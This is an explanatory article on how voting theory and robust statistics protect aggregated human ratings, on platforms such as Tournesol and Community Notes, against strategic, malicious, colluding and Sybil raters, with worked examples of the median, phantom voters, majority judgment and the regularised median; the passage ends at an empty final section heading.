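# Making aggregated human ratings resistant to manipulative raters

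## What is being aggregated and how raters can manipulate it

Rating aggregation combines many people's judgments of an item into a single score. Video sites use it to choose what to recommend, social networks to decide which crowd-written fact-checks to show, and AI companies to turn people's preferences between a language model's answers into a training signal. Some raters have a stake in the result, and they exaggerate, lie, agree on answers with friends beforehand or open extra accounts. Because most items get few ratings, a handful of dishonest ones can be enough to distort a score. Research on resisting manipulation draws on social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting) and robust statistics (the study of estimates that stay reasonable when some of the data is bad).

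### The table of ratings

The data form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. A rater is a person or account that submits ratings (called a "voter" in social choice papers), and an item is anything that gets rated, such as a video, a fact-checking note, or a model's answer. Each cell holds the score that the rater gave the item, though most cells are empty.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Item E |
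|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | | | 2 | |
| Rater 2 | 6 | | 9 | | |
| Rater 3 | 7 | | | | |
| Rater 4 | 8 | | | 4 | |
| Rater 5 | 7 | 3 | | | |

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses θₙₐ for the score that rater n gives item a, and ⊥ for a missing score. An aggregation rule takes the whole table of scores and returns one number per item. Each rater also has a weight wₙ, zero or more, which sets how much their scores count. A rater of weight 2 counts as much as two raters of weight 1 who give the same scores, and a rater of weight 0 has no effect on the result.

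This emptiness is called sparsity, and the empty cells are rarely random. In scientific peer review, an example from Allouah and colleagues, papers tend to go to reviewers who work close to the topic, and some reviewers prefer to take only papers that are easy to reject. An item's few ratings may come from an unrepresentative sample of raters, some habitually harsh and others habitually generous.

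Some platforms ask people to compare two items instead of rating each one, and a statistical model converts each rater's comparisons into the scores that fill the cells. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) discusses the tradeoffs between the two methods. A rating often takes one click, so platforms can collect many of them, but good items cluster at the top of the scale, where their ratings no longer distinguish them. A comparison takes more thought but separates the top items better. Scores from a comparison model also have no fixed maximum or minimum, which makes extreme reports more dangerous.

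When raters label facts, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, someone can in principle find the right answer (the ground truth) without asking them and use it to check their accuracy. Preferences usually have no such answer, because a preference is a fact about the person who holds it. If two honest raters disagree about which video deserves more viewers, no further measurement can show which of them is right.

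### How empty the table is in practice

Tournesol is an open-source platform on which volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one should be recommended more widely. *Tournesol* (2021), the paper that introduced the platform, describes its aim as building a large, secure and trustworthy database of human judgments. In 2024 the platform's developers counted over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. That is about 19 comparisons per user and, because each comparison involves two videos, 11 per video. In a table of users by videos, at most 380,000 of the 350 million cells can be filled, or roughly one in a thousand.

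Community Notes is X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X displays a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have since started similar systems.

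Three papers give its size at different dates. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used data from January 2025, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) used everything up to 2 December 2025, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used the release of 1 October 2026. The last column comes from simple division.

| Data up to | Notes | Ratings | Ratings per note |
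|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.85 million | 126.9 million | 69 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | 184 million | 84 |
| October 2026 | 3.13 million | 235.3 million | 75 |

By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had rated at least one note. With seventy-five ratings per note, only around 0.006% of the table was filled, far below Tournesol's ceiling. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that raters return to notes on the same authors' posts more often than chance would produce.

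Raters are also not keeping up with new notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per submitted note fell 35%. The total number of ratings therefore barely changed.

In January 2025, 7.9% of notes had the status "Helpful", 4.0% had "Not Helpful", and the remaining 88.1% had "Needs More Ratings". The share of notes with too few ratings is smaller than 88.1%, because a note also keeps that status when many people have rated it without reaching a consensus.

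### Four kinds of manipulator

A strategic rater misreports to bring the result closer to what they want. Suppose a site averages the ratings of item A, and Rater 5 thinks it deserves a 7. The other four ratings are 5, 6, 7 and 8. If Rater 5 honestly reports 7, the average is 6.6. If they report 9 instead, the average is exactly 7. Rater 5 has no malicious motive and only wants the score to match the rating they think is right.

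Some aggregation methods can lower an item's score when a user truthfully says they prefer it, which gives users who notice a reason to answer tactically next time. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model scores items by a weighted sum of two features. Item *a* has features (1, 0) and item *b* has (2, 0). When a user says that *a* is better than *b*, the model learns a lower weight for the first feature because *b* has more of it, and *a* loses points too. A third item with features (0, 1) keeps its score and may now overtake *a*. Many widely deployed methods for learning from comparisons, including those behind language models, don't guarantee that a preferred item's score won't fall in this way.

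The designer can't reason about a malicious rater's motives. Such a rater may report anything, including extreme scores, noise, or whatever does the most damage to an item they were paid to attack. Honest people rate only what they happen to have seen, so their ratings are sparse, but malicious raters aren't limited in this way. In simulations by Allouah and colleagues, each malicious rater scored all 300 items, while honest raters scored about 8% of them.

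A coalition is a set of raters who agree on their reports in advance. Each member alone may have little effect, but together they can pick one item with few ratings and outnumber its honest raters.

Sybil accounts are several accounts controlled by one person. Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years as a sign of the scale. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, study an adversary who holds a number of accounts and chooses freely which notes each one rates. The adversary can also study past ratings before acting, because X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. In the table, ten friends who coordinate look the same as one person with ten accounts, but the friends have a fair claim to ten votes and the person to only one. Against Sybil accounts, the designer can therefore try to remove the extra weight.

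### Five ratings, then one

The four honest ratings of item A, which are 5, 6, 7 and 8, add up to 26. If a malicious Rater 5 reports r, the mean is (26 + r) / 5, so Rater 5 can choose r to produce any mean. A report of −26 produces a mean of 0, and a report of 474 produces a mean of 100. Allouah and colleagues show that this holds for any number of raters and any positive weight: one rater who knows the other reports can set the mean to any value. A scale with fixed ends limits the manipulation. If reports have to lie between 0 and 10, Rater 5 can only move the mean between 5.2 and 7.2.

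Rater 5 can barely move the median, which is the middle value when the ratings are sorted. Whatever Rater 5 reports, the median of the five ratings lies between 6 and 7. A report of 474 gives a median of 7, the same as a report of 7 would.

Only a coalition can do more damage. Suppose colluding raters join the four honest ones one at a time, and each reports 100. The median is 7 with one colluder, 7.5 with two and 8 with three. With four, there are as many colluders as honest raters, and the median jumps to 54, halfway between 8 and 100. With five, it is 100.

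Only Rater 5 has rated item B, so its median is the score Rater 5 reported, 3. If Rater 5 had reported 474, the median would be 474. In the talk *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, Hoang (2023), a researcher at the Tournesol association, makes this the main objection to using the median online, because most things on the web never get a review and the first malicious rater to arrive can therefore set an item's median alone.

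Even with many ratings, a single rater can sometimes move the median a lot. Allouah and colleagues describe an item on which opinion splits evenly. If 100 raters give it 0 and another 100 give it 10, every value from 0 to 10 divides the ratings in half. Their convention picks the value nearest zero, so the score is 0. If one more rater gives it 10, the score becomes 10. Taking the midpoint in a tie would still let that rater move the score by 5. Controversial items are the most likely to split this way, and they are also where manipulators have most to gain.

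### Three kinds of protection

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The theory usually defines "gain" by assuming single-peaked preferences, which means that each rater has one best score and, on each side of it, likes scores less the farther away they are. The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of bad reports that can push the score arbitrarily far. Lipschitz resilience, which Allouah and colleagues introduced for sparse ratings, means that a rater of weight one can move any item's score by at most a chosen amount L.

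These sound like three strengths of the same medicine, and they aren't. Simple rules show how they come apart.

| Rule for an item's score | No gain from lying | Withstands a bad minority | Caps each rater's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | no | no | no |
| Median | yes | yes, below half | no |
| Highest rating | yes | no | no |
| Mean without the top and bottom fifth | no | yes, up to a fifth | no |
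| Upvotes minus downvotes | no | no | yes, at one point |

Suppose an item's score is the highest rating anyone gave it. This is a silly rule, but it is strategyproof, meaning that nobody who wants the score to be close to their honest rating can gain by lying. If your honest rating is higher than everyone else's, reporting it gives you exactly the score you want. If it is lower than someone else's, a lie can only change the score by raising it further from the one you want. Yet one malicious rater can make the score a million by reporting a million. Strategyproofness doesn't protect against raters who want to wreck the score, because it assumes that each rater wants a reasonable one.

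Dropping the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings and averaging the rest has the opposite properties. With five raters, this method discards a single extreme rating, but a rater can gain by lying. Rater 5 sincerely thinks item A deserves a 7. Reporting 7 leaves 6, 7 and 7 in the middle, for a score of 6.67, while reporting 8 leaves 6, 7 and 8, for a score of 7.

Scoring by upvotes minus downvotes caps each rater's influence at one point. It still rewards dishonesty, since a person who likes a video but finds it overrated can vote it down. In a crowd of fixed size, the cap keeps the damage from malicious raters finite, so in a narrow sense the rule never breaks down. But the damage grows with the number of malicious raters. If they make up 1% of the crowd, they can shift the score by 100 points in a crowd of 10,000 and by 100,000 points in a crowd of ten million. A useful breakdown point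 has to hold at every crowd size, and a cap on each rater doesn't guarantee one. Nor does a cap guarantee strategyproofness. Allouah and colleagues proved that their algorithm caps each rater's influence, but left its strategyproofness as an open question.

Sparse ratings weaken the middle kind of protection most. A breakdown point of one half applies to the ratings on a single item, and a small minority of all raters can easily be a majority of those who rated that item. At the rates in the simulations just mentioned, malicious raters score every item and honest raters score about 8% of them, so malicious raters supply half the ratings on a typical item once they make up about 7% of all raters. An item that no honest rater has scored has no honest majority to protect it. A cap still limits manipulation there, because each malicious rater can move the item's score by at most L.

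The protection a cap provides depends on whether it applies to raters or to individual ratings. Allouah and colleagues cap the influence of each rater, so F malicious raters can shift a score by at most F times L. The guarantee in *The Benefits of Diversity* is based on the number of individual ratings and comparisons, so its bound loosens with each additional rating the same person submits. The two bounds differ greatly on a platform like Community Notes, where a fifth of the raters do most of the rating. In practice, a cap per rater applies to each account, so someone who controls fifty accounts of weight one can move a score by up to fifty times L.

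## Choosing a rule that gives raters no reason to lie

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voters can sometimes gain by lying under almost every voting rule. Their theorem covers rules that take each rater's ranking of the possible outcomes and pick one outcome. If the rule can produce at least three outcomes and raters may hold any ranking of them, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular rater always gets their favourite among the outcomes the rule can produce. Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, state the theorem for outcomes on a line, the form that applies to scores. The theorem also applies when the outcomes are ways for a language model to behave and the raters are the people whose preferences train it.

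*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) repeats an old example of how raters lie, which Condorcet used against the Borda count, a rule that awards two points for a first place and one for a second.

| First | Second | Third | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 30 |
| B | A | C | 29 |
| C | A | B | 10 |
| B | C | A | 10 |
| A | C | B | 1 |
| C | B | A | 1 |

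B wins with 109 points, ahead of A with 101 and C with 33. The thirty voters in the top row prefer A, and each of them can take a point from B by pretending to prefer C to B. If eight do so, A and B tie at 101, and a ninth makes A the winner. C ends up with only 42 points, so the lie carries little risk of electing C.

The theorem's conditions suggest ways around it. With only two outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof. Payments also help. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) points to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, which charge people for the effect their reports have on everyone else. A site that wants a score between 0 and 10 and doesn't charge its raters can use neither approach, so it usually assumes something about what raters want.

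### One best score on a line

Duncan Black argued in 1948 that the answers to some questions, such as how warm to keep a room or how high to set a tax, have a natural order that everyone accepts, and that preferences over those answers should then be single-peaked. A rater whose peak is 7 prefers 6 to 5 and 8 to 9. They could prefer 5 to 8 or 8 to 5, so the assumption allows for raters who mind an inflated score much more than a low one.

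Take five raters with peaks 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If all are honest, the median is 5. Suppose the rater who wants a 9 considers lying while the other four report 2, 4, 5 and 7. Reporting less than 4 makes the median 4, reporting more than 5 makes it 5, and any report from 4 to 5 becomes the median itself. The highest median this rater can get is therefore 5, which an honest report already produces. The same check shows that none of the other raters can gain by lying either.

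| Rater's peak | Scores this rater can produce | Best of these for them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 to 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 to 5 | 5 |

The same argument proves the general case. With an odd number of raters, the two middle reports among everyone else's mark the ends of an interval, and the median is the point in that interval nearest to the remaining rater's report. A rater with single-peaked preferences likes the point nearest their peak best, so reporting their peak honestly gets them the best available result whatever the others report. The argument doesn't automatically extend to ratings with several dimensions, which have no single middle.

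Coalitions can't gain by lying either. To push the score above 5, a coalition needs at least one of the three raters at 2, 4 and 5 to report something higher than 5, and all three would be worse off. Pushing the score below 5 requires one of the raters at 5, 7 and 9, who would also be worse off. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) makes the same point about grades, that a group whose members all graded above the median can only lower it by changing their grades.

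This protection holds only if raters care about nothing but this item's score. If the raters at 7 and 9 pay the rater at 5 to report 7, the median rises to 7. Instead of paying, they could return the favour on another item, which is harder to spot. The proof also assumes a fixed list of raters. Someone who opens two more accounts and reports 9 from each can also raise the median to 7.

The median also minimises the total distance from the peaks. In the example, the distances add up to 10, against 10.4 for the mean. Jennings and colleagues prove that a rule is manipulable if it always minimises the sum of squared distances, as the mean does, or the sum of distances raised to any other power above one.

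### The trouble with an even number

When the number of ratings is even, most statistical software computes the median by averaging the two middle values, which can give raters a reason to lie. Suppose one rater wants a score of 0 and another wants 1. If both report honestly, the score is 0.5, but the first rater can get 0 by reporting −1 instead.

The solution is to add one fixed vote, chosen before anyone rates, whenever the number of real votes is even. With a fixed vote at 0.5, honest reports of 0 and 1 still give 0.5, but changing the 0 to −1 no longer affects the result, because the middle of −1, 0.5 and 1 is also 0.5. Allouah and colleagues pick the middle value nearest zero, which is equivalent to placing the fixed vote at 0.

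### Phantom votes

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that fixed votes of this kind generate every strategyproof rule that treats raters equally and looks only at their reported peaks. For n raters, any such rule has the form

score = med(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ)

where r₁ to rₙ are the reports and α₀ to αₙ are n + 1 fixed values, which Moulin called phantom voters. The total is 2n + 1, always an odd number, so the median is never in doubt.

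Strategyproofness forces this form because it prevents raters from gaining by exaggerating. If a report is below the score, replacing it with the lowest possible report can't change the result. Otherwise, a rater who honestly held one of those two opinions could gain by reporting the other. Likewise, replacing a report above the score with the highest possible report can't change the result. The rule's scores when every rater reports either the minimum or the maximum therefore determine its scores in all other cases. Since raters count equally, those scores depend only on how many raters report the maximum, and αₖ is the score when k raters do so and the rest report the minimum.

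Five raters on a scale from 0 to 10 need six phantoms. Moving them produces very different rules.

| Phantoms | What the rule does | Score for 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | Score for 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | ordinary median | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | highest rating | 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | "linear median" | 5 | 4 |
| 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 | leaves 5 only if all five raters are on the same side of it | 5 | 5 |
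| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | always 5 | 5 | 5 |

For raters to be able to reach every score, the lowest phantom must be at the bottom of the scale and the highest at the top. These two cancel out, leaving the designer n − 1 phantoms to place. Jennings and colleagues show that the aggregate score then always lies between the lowest and highest reports, so if all raters report the same score, that is the result.

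The linear median spaces its phantoms evenly. When all raters report 0 or 10, it equals the mean, and Jennings and colleagues prove that no other strategyproof rule does this. It is also much more stable than the ordinary median on controversial items. On the item with 100 ratings of 0 and 100 of 10, one more 10 moves the ordinary median across the whole scale, but moves the linear median only from 5 to about 5.02. With n ratings on this scale, no rater can shift the score by more than 10/n by changing their report, because neighbouring phantoms are 10/n apart.

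The drawback is that the linear median needs a numerical scale with meaningful intervals, because its phantoms are evenly spaced, whereas an ordinary median also works with grades such as "Good" and "Poor". The linear median can also ignore a change of opinion that everyone shares. If reports of 1, 1, 1, 8, 8 rise to 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, the score stays at 4. Balinski and Laraki require the score to rise in such a case, which rules out phantoms anywhere but at the two ends of the scale. Jennings dropped that requirement in a doctoral thesis, *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, so that strategyproof rules could handle polarised electorates better. Jennings's approach seems the better choice for a site that already collects numbers and where split opinion is a concern.

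### Unequal weights and changing numbers

Sites often want some raters to count more than others. If the rater at 9 has a weight of 3, the reports become 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 and the median is 7. The rule stays strategyproof because this rater can still only move the median within an interval set by the others' reports, though the interval is now 2 to 7 instead of 4 to 5. A rater's own reports must not affect the weights. For example, giving extra weight to people who agree with the majority creates a new reason to lie.

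Moulin also found the general form for rules that treat raters unequally:

score = max over all groups S of min(β_S, lowest report in S)

Each group S of raters has a ceiling β_S. A group can raise the score to the lowest rating among its members, or to its ceiling if that is lower. The final score is the highest that any group can reach. For the weighted median, a group's ceiling is 10 if it holds more than half the weight and 0 if it holds less. In the example, the raters at 7 and 9 hold four-sevenths of the weight, so they can raise the score to 7. Arribillaga and Massó call rules of this form generalised median voter schemes.

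The formula is awkward to compute, because the number of groups doubles with each extra rater and passes a billion at thirty. Jennings and colleagues replace it with what they call a grading curve, for rules in which only a group's share of the weight matters. Let W(y) be the share of total weight held by raters who report y or more. Then

score = the highest y for which g(W(y)) ≥ y

where the curve g gives the highest score that a given share of the weight can justify. For the ordinary median on a scale from 0 to 10, g jumps from 0 to 10 at one half. For the linear median, g(x) = 10x. With a weight of 3 on the rater at 9, five-sevenths of the weight supports a score of 5, but only four-sevenths supports anything between 5 and 7. Four-sevenths of 10 is 5.71, so that is the weighted linear median, against 7 for the weighted median.

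Jennings and colleagues show that a single curve can work for any number of raters exactly when the rule is consistent, meaning that if two separate groups of raters each produce the same score, pooling them gives that score again. They also show that under a consistent strategyproof rule that can produce every score, nobody does better by abstaining, which is useful on platforms where people choose what to rate.

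A consistent rule gives an item with one report of 9 the same score as an item with a thousand reports of 9, which is awkward when ratings are sparse. Suppose a designer instead adds five fixed votes at 5 to every item. Four raters who all report 9 leave the score at 5, and so do another four on their own, but the eight together raise it to 9. This rule is inconsistent because it requires more evidence to move the score. The regularised median serves the same purpose, but holds the score near a default with a penalty instead of extra votes.

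### When the assumption fails

The argument that the median gives raters no reason to lie assumes that their preferences are single-peaked. Suppose a rater wants a disputed item either promoted or buried, and so likes a score of 9 best and 5 least. If the other reports are 2, 4, 5 and 7, an honest report of 9 gives a median of 5. Reporting 2 instead gives a median of 4, which the rater prefers.

Phantoms can reduce the problem without removing it. Arribillaga and Massó compare rules by which preferences would give a rater some opportunity to lie successfully. By that standard, one median rule is at least as manipulable as another if its outermost phantoms span at least as wide a range, and its second and second-to-last phantoms do too. With five raters, the linear median's second and fifth phantoms are at 2 and 8, while the ordinary median's are at 0 and 10, so the linear median is less manipulable.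 Their comparison doesn't measure how often these opportunities arise or how much a rater gains by lying.

A more common failure arises because sites mostly use scores to decide which video or answer comes first. Suppose three people rate two items, A and B, and the third truly thinks A deserves a 5 and B a 4.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3, honest | Median | Rater 3, lying | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
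| A | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Rater 3 prefers A, but honest ratings put B first. By reporting 7 for A, Rater 3 makes A the winner. The lie makes A's score less accurate in Rater 3's view, but a rater who cares about the order will accept that. Each median is still strategyproof on its own.

Balinski and Laraki distinguish two kinds of strategyproof rule. A rule is strategyproof in grading if a rater can't bring an item's score closer to their own grade by misreporting. It is strategyproof in ranking if, whenever A finishes ahead of B, a rater who graded B higher can neither raise B's score nor lower A's. They prove that no rule can be strategyproof in ranking if it treats raters and items equally, responds in the right direction to better grades, never produces a cycle, and ranks any two items without regard to a third.

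The proof supposes that a method is strategyproof in ranking. Every rater who prefers A to B could then switch to the top grade for A and the bottom grade for B without changing the final order of A and B, so only the number of raters on each side would matter. That is simple majority rule, which can produce a cycle. If one rater ranks A above B above C, another B above C above A, and a third C above A above B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

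### Majority judgment and its critics

They accept this limit and propose majority judgment, which is meant to make manipulation hard. Voters grade every candidate in words, for instance from Excellent down to Insufficient. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) defines a candidate's majority-grade as the highest grade that an absolute majority supports. The method ranks candidates by majority-grade. To break a tie, it removes one copy of that grade from each tied candidate's list and compares the majority-grades of what is left, repeating as necessary.

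In 2015 a jury of six in Paris used majority judgment to rank applicants for doctoral fellowships. One applicant had one Excellent, four Very Goods and one Good. Another had two Excellents, two Very Goods, one Good and one Passable. Both had a majority-grade of Very Good. After two Very Goods were removed from each, the first applicant's majority-grade was still Very Good and the second's had dropped to Good, so the first ranked higher.

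Paris also adopted a version for its participatory budget in 2020. According to *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023), the city converts each project's grades to percentages before ranking the projects. This makes projects with different numbers of grades comparable, but a percentage based on few grades is easier to distort.

The case for majority judgment rests on a weaker property that Balinski and Laraki call partial strategyproofness in ranking. A voter who is unhappy with the order of two candidates may be able to raise the one they prefer or lower the other, but never both. In the table above, Rater 3 can raise A but can't lower B, because their rating of 4 for B is already below B's median. If the site averaged ratings instead, Rater 3 could do both.

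A poll from the 2012 French presidential election gives some idea of how much this helps. Balinski and Laraki publish the grades that 737 voters gave François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy on a seven-step scale from Outstanding to To Reject. About 40% graded Sarkozy higher. Three-quarters of these had already graded Sarkozy above his median and Hollande below his, so they couldn't change either majority-grade by exaggerating. The table shows what would happen if Sarkozy's supporters gave him Outstanding and Hollande To Reject while everyone else stayed honest. The averages use 6 points for Outstanding down to 0 for To Reject.

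| | All honest | That three-quarters exaggerate | All Sarkozy supporters exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande, majority-grade | Good | Good | Fair |
| Sarkozy, majority-grade | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Hollande, average | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.42 |
| Sarkozy, average | 2.48 | 2.90 | 3.08 |

Under averaging, Sarkozy wins as soon as the first three-quarters exaggerate. Majority judgment resists their exaggeration but fails when the remaining quarter also exaggerates. Balinski and Laraki argue that people in this last group, who liked both candidates or disliked both, have less reason to manipulate. That is plausible, but the result then depends on their restraint as well as on the rule. Simulations that resampled ballots from several polls and experiments also found majority judgment harder to manipulate than averaging, approval voting and the Borda count.

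Balinski and Laraki add a stronger result for polarised pairs of candidates. A pair is polarised if any voter who grades one candidate higher than another voter does grades the other candidate no higher than that voter does. For these pairs, majority judgment is the only method meeting their conditions that is fully strategyproof in ranking when the electorate is large and the scale has enough grades. They think people are most tempted to lie in this situation. However, completely polarised pairs are rare. Even with Hollande and Sarkozy, only about 47% of the ballots fit the pattern.

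The political scientist Jack Nagel objected that having several grades may tempt voters to exaggerate, even when they know nothing about how others will vote. Balinski and Laraki reply that only experience can settle the question and that, so far, voters haven't behaved that way. But much of that experience comes from polls and from experiments run alongside real elections, where an exaggerated grade couldn't change who took office, so it is weak evidence of how voters behave when their grades can affect the result.

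Other critics dislike the fact that majority judgment can overrule a majority. Balinski and Laraki give an example with seven voters:

| Voter | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fair |
| 2 | Very Good | Good |
| 3 | Fair | Poor |
| 4 | Poor | To Reject |
| 5 | Fair | Excellent |
| 6 | Poor | Very Good |
| 7 | To Reject | Very Good |

Four of the seven voters prefer A, but B wins with a majority-grade of Good against A's Fair. Balinski and Laraki consider this a merit, because the four prefer A only slightly and the other three feel strongly about B. But the four can make A win by grading A Outstanding and B To Reject. Balinski and Laraki answer that widespread manipulation at worst restores the majority's choice. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that manipulation would be disastrous, but the minority with strong preferences still wins only as long as the majority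 grades honestly.

*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) notes that the method was originally meant only for grading, as in wine tasting, and needs a tie-breaking rule before it can elect anyone. Its strongest guarantee, strategyproofness, still applies fully only to grading. A site that shows each item's median and lets readers draw their own conclusions gets the full benefit, but a site that sorts items by their medians gets only part of it.

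### Raters who sincerely want the worst

Someone paid to push an item's rating as low as possible has a single-peaked preference with its peak at 0. They report 0, which is honest about what they want. The theory doesn't distinguish this motive from a low opinion of the item, so a strategyproof rule treats them like any other rater. Balinski and Laraki mention a judge who tried to manipulate the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics for reasons unrelated to the skating.

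Strategyproofness makes extreme reports no more powerful than moderate ones on the same side of the score. With peaks at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the rater at 4 could report 0 and the median would still be 5. But strategyproofness doesn't protect the score from saboteurs who outnumber the other raters. If six saboteurs join those five raters and report 0, the median becomes 0, and nobody has lied because 0 is the score the saboteurs want.

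Under the ordinary median, an item's first rater sets its score alone, and the same is true of every other strategyproof rule that lets a single rater reach every score. With one rater, Moulin's formula takes the median of the rater's report and two phantoms. For the rater to be able to reach every score, the phantoms have to sit at the two ends of the scale, so the median is always the report itself. To prevent this and keep the rule strategyproof, the designer has to put some scores out of a lone rater's reach.

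## Capping each rater's influence when an item has few ratings

One way to limit a lone rater is to start every item at a default score and let each rater move it only a short distance. An item with one rating then stays near the default, whatever the rating is, while an item with many ratings can end up anywhere on the scale. Lipschitz resilience makes this idea precise. Allouah and colleagues call a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if, for every possible table of ratings, every rater n and every item a,

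|score of a with rater n − score of a without rater n| ≤ L

The condition applies to every table, so it holds even when all the other raters are lying. Removing one rater changes a score by at most L, so removing F raters changes it by at most F times L. A rater who swaps one report for another can move the score by up to 2L, because the swap is equivalent to leaving and then rejoining with the new report.

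If raters have unequal weights, the definition compares the scores that the same ratings produce under two sets of weights, w and w′:

|score of a under w − score of a under w′| ≤ L × (|w₁ − w₁′| + … + |w_N − w_N′|)

A rater of weight 0.3 can therefore move a score by at most 0.3L. If a site raises that weight to 0.5, no score changes by more than 0.2L. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

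The cap applies to each item separately, so an account that rates 300 items can move each of them by up to L. It can also close a gap of 2L between two competing items by raising one and lowering the other.

The median fails the definition even with a huge number of raters, because one more rating can move it too far when the ratings are evenly split. For any cap L, if half the ratings are 0 and half are 2L, adding another 2L moves the median from 0 to 2L, which is twice the cap.

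### The regularised median

Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the quadratically regularised median, or QrMed. For an item with ratings θₙ and weights wₙ, QrMed is the value of z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ wₙ |z − θₙ|

The sum on the right is the weighted total distance from the ratings, which the ordinary median minimises. The term on the left penalises moving away from 0, the default score. This penalty is steep when L is small and weakens as L grows, so QrMed approaches the median.

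It helps to picture the score as a bead on a line. Each rater pulls the bead towards their rating with a force equal to their weight, however far away the rating is, and a spring pulls it back towards 0 with a force of z / L. Calicarpa's *Secure stats*, a set of slides on the method, describes the principle as "one person, one unit force". The bead stops where the forces cancel:

z = L × (weight of raters above z − weight of raters below z)

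It can also stop at someone's rating, if going any further would turn that rater's pull against it.

The table shows some results for L = 0.1 when every rater has weight 1.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | QrMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| five 1s | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| twenty 1s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| twenty 1s and five −1s | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| twenty 1s and twelve −1s | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 |
| a hundred 0s and a hundred 10s | 5 | 0 | 0 |
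| a hundred 0s and a hundred and one 10s | 5.02 | 10 | 0.1 |

Each rater pulls the score toward their rating with a force of 1, and the spring pulls it back toward 0 with a force of 10 times the score. A single rater can therefore move the score at most 0.1 from 0, whether they report 10 or a million. Five raters who report 1 move it to 0.5. Twenty raters who report 1 have enough force to hold the score at 2, but it stops at 1 because that is their rating. Holding it there takes only ten of their twenty units of force, so five opponents who report −1 don't change the score. Twelve opponents lower it to 0.1 × (20 − 12) = 0.8. In the last two rows, one extra rating moves the median by 10 and QrMed by 0.1.

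With few ratings, all of them far from the default, QrMed is upvotes minus downvotes, multiplied by L. Once there are enough ratings, their values limit the score, and QrMed behaves like a median. This removes the main weakness of counting upvotes, where the damage from malicious raters keeps growing with their number even when honest raters are in the majority. On the item with twenty ratings of 1, it takes more than thirty malicious raters reporting enormous values to push the score above 1. Allouah and colleagues also prove that QrMed always lies between 0 and the median, inclusive.

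### Why no rater can exceed the cap

The proof compares slopes. Let ℓ(z) stand for the expression that QrMed minimises.

1. The penalty z² / (2L) has slope z / L, which rises by 1/L for each unit of z. Each distance term has slope −wₙ to the left of the rating and +wₙ to the right, so its slope never falls. Between any two points q and q′, with q′ the larger, the slope of ℓ therefore rises by at least (q′ − q) / L. This property is called strong convexity. It guarantees that ℓ has exactly one minimum, so QrMed needs no rule for breaking ties.
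2. Now change the weights from w to w′, which turns ℓ into a new expression ℓ′. Since |z − θₙ| always has a slope between −1 and 1, the slopes of ℓ and ℓ′ differ at any point by at most D, the total change in the weights.
3. Let q minimise ℓ and q′ minimise ℓ′, and suppose q′ is larger than q. The slope of ℓ is at least 0 just to the right of q, so by step 1 it is at least (q′ − q) / L just to the left of q′. The slope of ℓ′ is at most 0 just to the left of q′, so by step 2 the slope of ℓ there is at most D.
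4. It follows that (q′ − q) / L ≤ D, and so q′ − q ≤ L × D. If q′ is smaller than q, the same argument works in mirror image.

The ratings don't appear in the bound, because |z − θₙ| has the same slope whether the rating is one unit away or a million. Step 2 would fail for squared distances, which lead to the mean, because their slopes grow with distance and a more extreme rating would therefore pull harder on the result.

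### What the cap costs

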